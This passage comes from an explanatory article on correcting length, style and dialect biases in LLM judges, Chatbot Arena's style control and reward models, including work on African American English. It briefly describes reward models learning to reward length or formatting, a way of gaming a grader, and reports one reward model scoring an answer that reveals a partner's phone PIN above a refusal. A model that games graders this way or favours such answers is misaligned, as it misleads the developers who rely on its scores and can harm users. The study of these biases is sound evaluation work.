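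The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that uses human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models to compare, this gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It also made the win rates less sensitive to instructions about length, but not for every model:

| Model | Win rate, concise and detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise and detailed |
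|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 22.0% |

For the older GPT-4, the difference between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Some of the remaining difference may reflect quality, because a brief answer can leave out something useful, but developers can still exploit it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a small Llama-based model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length requested in its instructions.

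A developer could exploit this correction by shortening a chatbot's weak answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and setting the length difference to zero would remove them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty for large values of φ_m, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality first.

### Style control on a leaderboard of human votes

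Human voters have style preferences too. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous models' answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength β, such that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the leaderboard, added style to this formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k·z_k)

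Each z_k measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. LMSYS used four features: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each, it computed

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and then put the results on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens counts for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the formula to the votes gives the γ values and new β values, and the new ranking uses only the β values.

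Length mattered far more than formatting, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one unit on the common scale would have a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

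The models scored so closely that an advantage of a few percentage points was enough to reorder them. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini dropped from joint 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from joint 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Those models are now old, but leaderboards still use the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends it to emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, because newer models had begun to write more emotionally. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses style control. A newer option for judges is multicalibration, which *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tested on groups defined by answer length.

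All of these corrections work on a grader's verdicts or on votes and leave the grader unchanged. A reward model trained on the original votes can still learn to reward length. Style control also corrects only for the features someone has thought to count.

### Training pairs that separate style from substance

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair, training minimises

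loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where r is the reward model's score. If the preferred answer is usually longer, the model can reduce this loss by learning to reward length.

A developer can weaken that link by adding two kinds of pairs. In one kind, both answers have the same style, but one has a mistake, and the correct answer should score higher. In the other, the content is the same and only the style differs, so the scores should be equal. With d for the difference between the two scores, a suitable loss for a tie is

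loss = −½·log σ(d) − ½·log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when d, the difference between the two versions' scores, is zero. A model that scores the wordier version 2 points higher has a loss of 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both versions the same.

Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a paper on biases in models of human preferences, gives instructions for having a language model do this in two steps. To make a pair that differs in vagueness, the model first rewrites an answer so that it touches on many aspects without explaining any of them. It then rewrites the vague version to explain one relevant aspect in depth, at about the same length. Similar instructions produce a pair that differs in jargon. Because the same language model writes both versions, a reward model can't distinguish them by traces of machine rewriting.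 But the vague and precise answers also differ in substance, so a reward model should prefer one of them.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained graders on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had a feature that made it misleadingly appealing. In one illustration, the good answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the bad answer cites an invented reference work to claim the opposite. The pairs cover 12 kinds of bias, including length, formatting, confident tone, flattery and unnecessary detail. The researchers used contrastive training for reward models and reinforcement learning for judges that write out their verdicts. They report that both became less biased and largely kept their general accuracy.

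Such training could create the opposite bias if an attractive feature appears only in bad answers. Suppose 50 training pairs have an invented citation in the worse answer and no pair has a citation in the better one. A grader that rejects every answer with a citation gets all 50 right, but it would also mark down answers with real sources. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the citation would prevent this. A test for the new bias also needs such pairs, because the overcorrected grader would score well on a test where only bad answers have citations.

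The 12 biases include gender and race but not dialect. The pairs for gender and race vary identity cues in an answer, which differs from writing the answer in AAE.

### Changing how the judge works

Someone who rents a judge from another company can't retrain it but can change the prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judges. In the plain version, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Other versions ask it to reason step by step, or to score five criteria such as accuracy and completeness. With position swapping, the judge compares the answers twice, in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts conflict. The combined strategy uses reasoning, criteria and swapping.

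Soumik measured style bias using 50 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other had headings, lists and bold text. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference.

Soumik also measured agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot comparisons, and accuracy on 200 pairs from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. The three percentages in each cell are for the plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning and the combined strategy.

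| Judge | Style bias, plain prompt | MT-Bench agreement | LLMBar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 66.0%, 66.2%, 65.5% | 83.5%, 83.5%, 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 63.5%, 65.5%, 71.0% | 80.0%, 83.0%, 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 58.0%, 65.2%, 69.5% | 74.0%, 87.0%, 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 65.0%, 66.0%, 69.5% | 66.5%, 70.5%, 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 65.0%, 65.4%, 65.7% | 73.4%, 76.4%, 65.3% |

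Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice, because it didn't lower agreement for any judge on either set. It also reduced style bias more consistently than the other strategies, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, though both judges still strongly favoured formatted text.

The combined strategy did best on MT-Bench, but it did not remove style bias. Claude's agreement with humans rose by 11.5 percentage points while its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini Pro's bias hardly changed (0.74), and Llama's fell only to 0.35. Choosing a strategy by its agreement with humans could therefore leave the style bias in place.

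On LLMBar, the combined strategy lowered accuracy by 13 points for Llama, 8 for GPT-4o and 7 for Gemini Pro. The likely cause is position swapping, which turns conflicting verdicts into ties, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Swapping alone lowered accuracy for all five judges. On MT-Bench, by contrast, humans had called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so additional ties could be correct.

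Claude's and Gemini Flash's gains from the combined strategy remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain from reasoning also remains significant, and its two statistical tests give different results.

Reasoning also shifted GPT-4o's and Claude's preferences toward longer answers. Soumik made 50 pairs in which the longer answer added mostly filler. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had almost no preference for the longer answer (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). With reasoning, their scores rose to 0.26 and 0.06. With the combined strategy, they were 0.28 and 0.14, and Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Developers who change a prompt to reduce one bias therefore need to measure the others again.

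Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and the five judges are now several generations old. Newer ones may have quite different biases, since these five differed widely from each other. The study also had a single author, and Gemini Flash wrote the style pairs.

### When length and formatting help the reader

Zero style bias isn't necessarily the right target. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it includes a step that a shorter one lacks.

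Soumik and a volunteer each chose which version they would rather read and use in 30 of the style pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, equivalent to a bias score of about 0.14. On the same pairs, the judges chose it between 53% (GPT-4o) and 97% (Gemini Pro) of the time. The human figure could easily be off by 13 points, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even so, Gemini Pro's preference for formatting is much stronger than their answers could justify.

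The judges' preferences also depended on the topic:

| Topic | Gemini Pro | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.45 |

Claude had no overall preference for formatting in stories but always chose it in mathematics, where headings and lists are more likely to help. Part of its apparent bias could therefore be good judgement. Removing formatting before judging, as Soumik advises, would also stop the judge from rewarding any formatting that helps the reader. GPT-4o's average of 0.10 looks nearly neutral only because its preference for plain stories offsets its preference for formatted facts.

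Length control has the same problem. LMSYS warns that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and its regression can't separate the two effects. Suppose users choose model A over model B 62% of the time because A shows its working, which also makes its answers one unit longer on the common scale. With a γ of 0.249, style control would lower A's predicted win rate to 56%, even though users needed the extra length. Arena gives a similar warning about sentiment, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

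Experiments can separate the effect of length from that of completeness, which a regression on existing votes can't do. Besides the pairs with added filler, Soumik made 25 pairs by cutting good answers to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A correction that stops a judge from rewarding filler should leave this result unchanged.

### Reward models on African American English

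Far more corrections have been tested for style bias in reward models and language-model judges than for bias against AAE, which has hardly any. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire and colleagues, audits the bias against AAE without offering a correction, but it shows what a correction would need to change.

The researchers started with RewardBench, a test for reward models in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming examples, leaving 1,843. They then used rule-based tools to rewrite the prompts and both answers with AAE grammar and spelling. They assumed that the better answer was still better after this change, so a reward model should choose it in both versions.

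All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or about 74 more wrong choices in 1,843, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For a mainstream English request for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

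One of the 17, OffsetBias, was trained on data designed to reduce other biases in graders. It was among the most accurate on mainstream English, at 88%, but its accuracy on AAE was still 5 points lower. Without a version trained on ordinary data for comparison, it's impossible to tell whether the debiasing affected the dialect gap.

Mire and colleagues also compared each answer's scores in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and mainstream versions written by people, only six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, while nine scored AAE significantly higher.

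The human-written pairs were mostly tweets, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, although reward models normally score text with one. In an earlier study, AAE speakers rated the spelling tool's machine-made AAE 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have scored it lower for being unnatural as well as for its dialect.

In another test, the reward models were given a prompt in AAE and scored the same answer written in AAE and in mainstream English. They all favoured the mainstream version, and most favoured it only slightly less than when the prompt was in mainstream English. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it towards mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in. This may not be a fault, since some AAE speakers prefer chatbots that reply in mainstream English.

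### A preference that changes with the task

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a much less consistent pattern in ten newer reward models. She used reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in their dialect. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the mainstream version of the problem and once after the AAE version. The gap is

Δr = r(mainstream problem, answer) − r(AAE problem, answer)

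so a positive gap means a higher score after mainstream English. These are the averages over all ten models:

| Task | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the gaps were small, at no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and all except the mathematics gap were significant. Every reward model favoured mainstream English on some tasks and AAE on others. Further training could reverse the preference. Among the reward models from the research institute AI2, the average gap was +0.41 for the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 after instruction tuning.

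Elle then scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as "regardless". The words alone therefore don't explain the lower scores that AAE receives in some contexts.

### Why a simple adjustment won't work

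The simplest correction would add a constant to the score whenever a text is in AAE. The average gap across Elle's four tasks, weighted equally, is 0.06. Adding 0.06 to every AAE score would bring that average to zero, but the gaps on the individual tasks would become +0.37, −0.02, −0.14 and −0.20. The average absolute gap would rise from 0.17 to 0.18.

A separate constant for each task would do better on those four tasks, but a chatbot's users don't label their requests by task, and the constants would need to change after each retraining. For example, the correction of 0.41 for the base Llama model, if applied to the later model, would change its gap from −0.19 to −0.60.

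A more basic problem with adding a constant is that, like a separate cut-off, it leaves the ranking within a dialect unchanged, and training usually depends on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. If a reward model wrongly scores one AAE answer 3.1 and a better one 2.9, adding 0.5 gives 3.6 and 3.4, and the worse answer still scores higher. No constant could therefore recover the four points of accuracy that Mire and colleagues' reward models lost on AAE. For the same reason, a gap between Elle's two versions of a problem doesn't by itself show that a reward model would choose worse answers for AAE speakers. The gap matters when a developer uses the scores directly, for example to keep only conversations above a cut-off.

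Adjusting the scores of individual words is no more promising. AAE words are already preferred in isolation, and raising their scores would strengthen that preference. It would also widen the gap in logic and planning, where the AAE versions already score higher. A word would also get the same bonus whether the answer was good or bad.

Elle also tested whether the problem comes from how language models split text into pieces. They often keep a common mainstream word whole but split an AAE spelling into several pieces. She removed this difference by making nine language models read text one character at a time. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. She tested ordinary language models on solving problems, not grading, but developers build graders from such models.

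Elle's result is more relevant to training. She computed how each of nine models would change if it learned to predict a given text. The changes for the mainstream and AAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated mainstream problems. This suggests that what a model learns from mainstream examples may not carry over well to AAE. But the measure includes learning to predict the spelling, so it may overstate the difference in what the model learns about the problem. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect (0.36).

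### Steering a model towards AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* presents one of the few corrections tested on real AAE. The method, activation steering, changes a model's internal activations while it runs and needs no retraining. The paper tested it on language models, not on reward models or quality judges.

The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and mainstream texts through each model and recorded its internal state at every layer. The average difference between the two gives a direction v for each layer. They then selected the four layers that most affected whether the model continued AAE text in AAE. At each of these layers, steering changes the internal state h to

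h + β·w·v

where w is the layer's weight and β sets the overall strength. Because later layers process the result together with the rest of the text, the effect on the output can depend on context, unlike a constant added to a final score.

The test closest to grading was sentiment classification. Without steering, the six models gave an AAE text and its mainstream version the same label in 51% to 80% of cases. Steering raised agreement for all six models by 4 to 14 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, went from 74% to 86%. Prompting and a light form of fine-tuning helped less.

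Agreement between two labels doesn't show that either is right. If a model labels an AAE text angry and the mainstream version neutral, steering could make the labels agree by changing the neutral one to angry. The study doesn't compare the steered labels with correct ones, so it shows greater consistency but not greater accuracy.

In the other main test, the models chose between an AAE and a mainstream continuation of an AAE text. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Choices after mainstream text changed by no more than 3 points. This is useful for a writing assistant that would otherwise "correct" its user, but a reward model steered this way might start to prefer answers in AAE without getting better at recognising which AAE answer is correct.

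Developers could adapt the pairs they use against style bias for a more direct test. AAE speakers would rewrite each prompt and its two answers in AAE and confirm which answer is better. A developer would then train one reward model with these pairs and one without them, and compare the two models' accuracy on new AAE pairs. Mire and colleagues call for human-written preference data of this kind, but they warn that better data may not remove racial biases that a model learned earlier in training.
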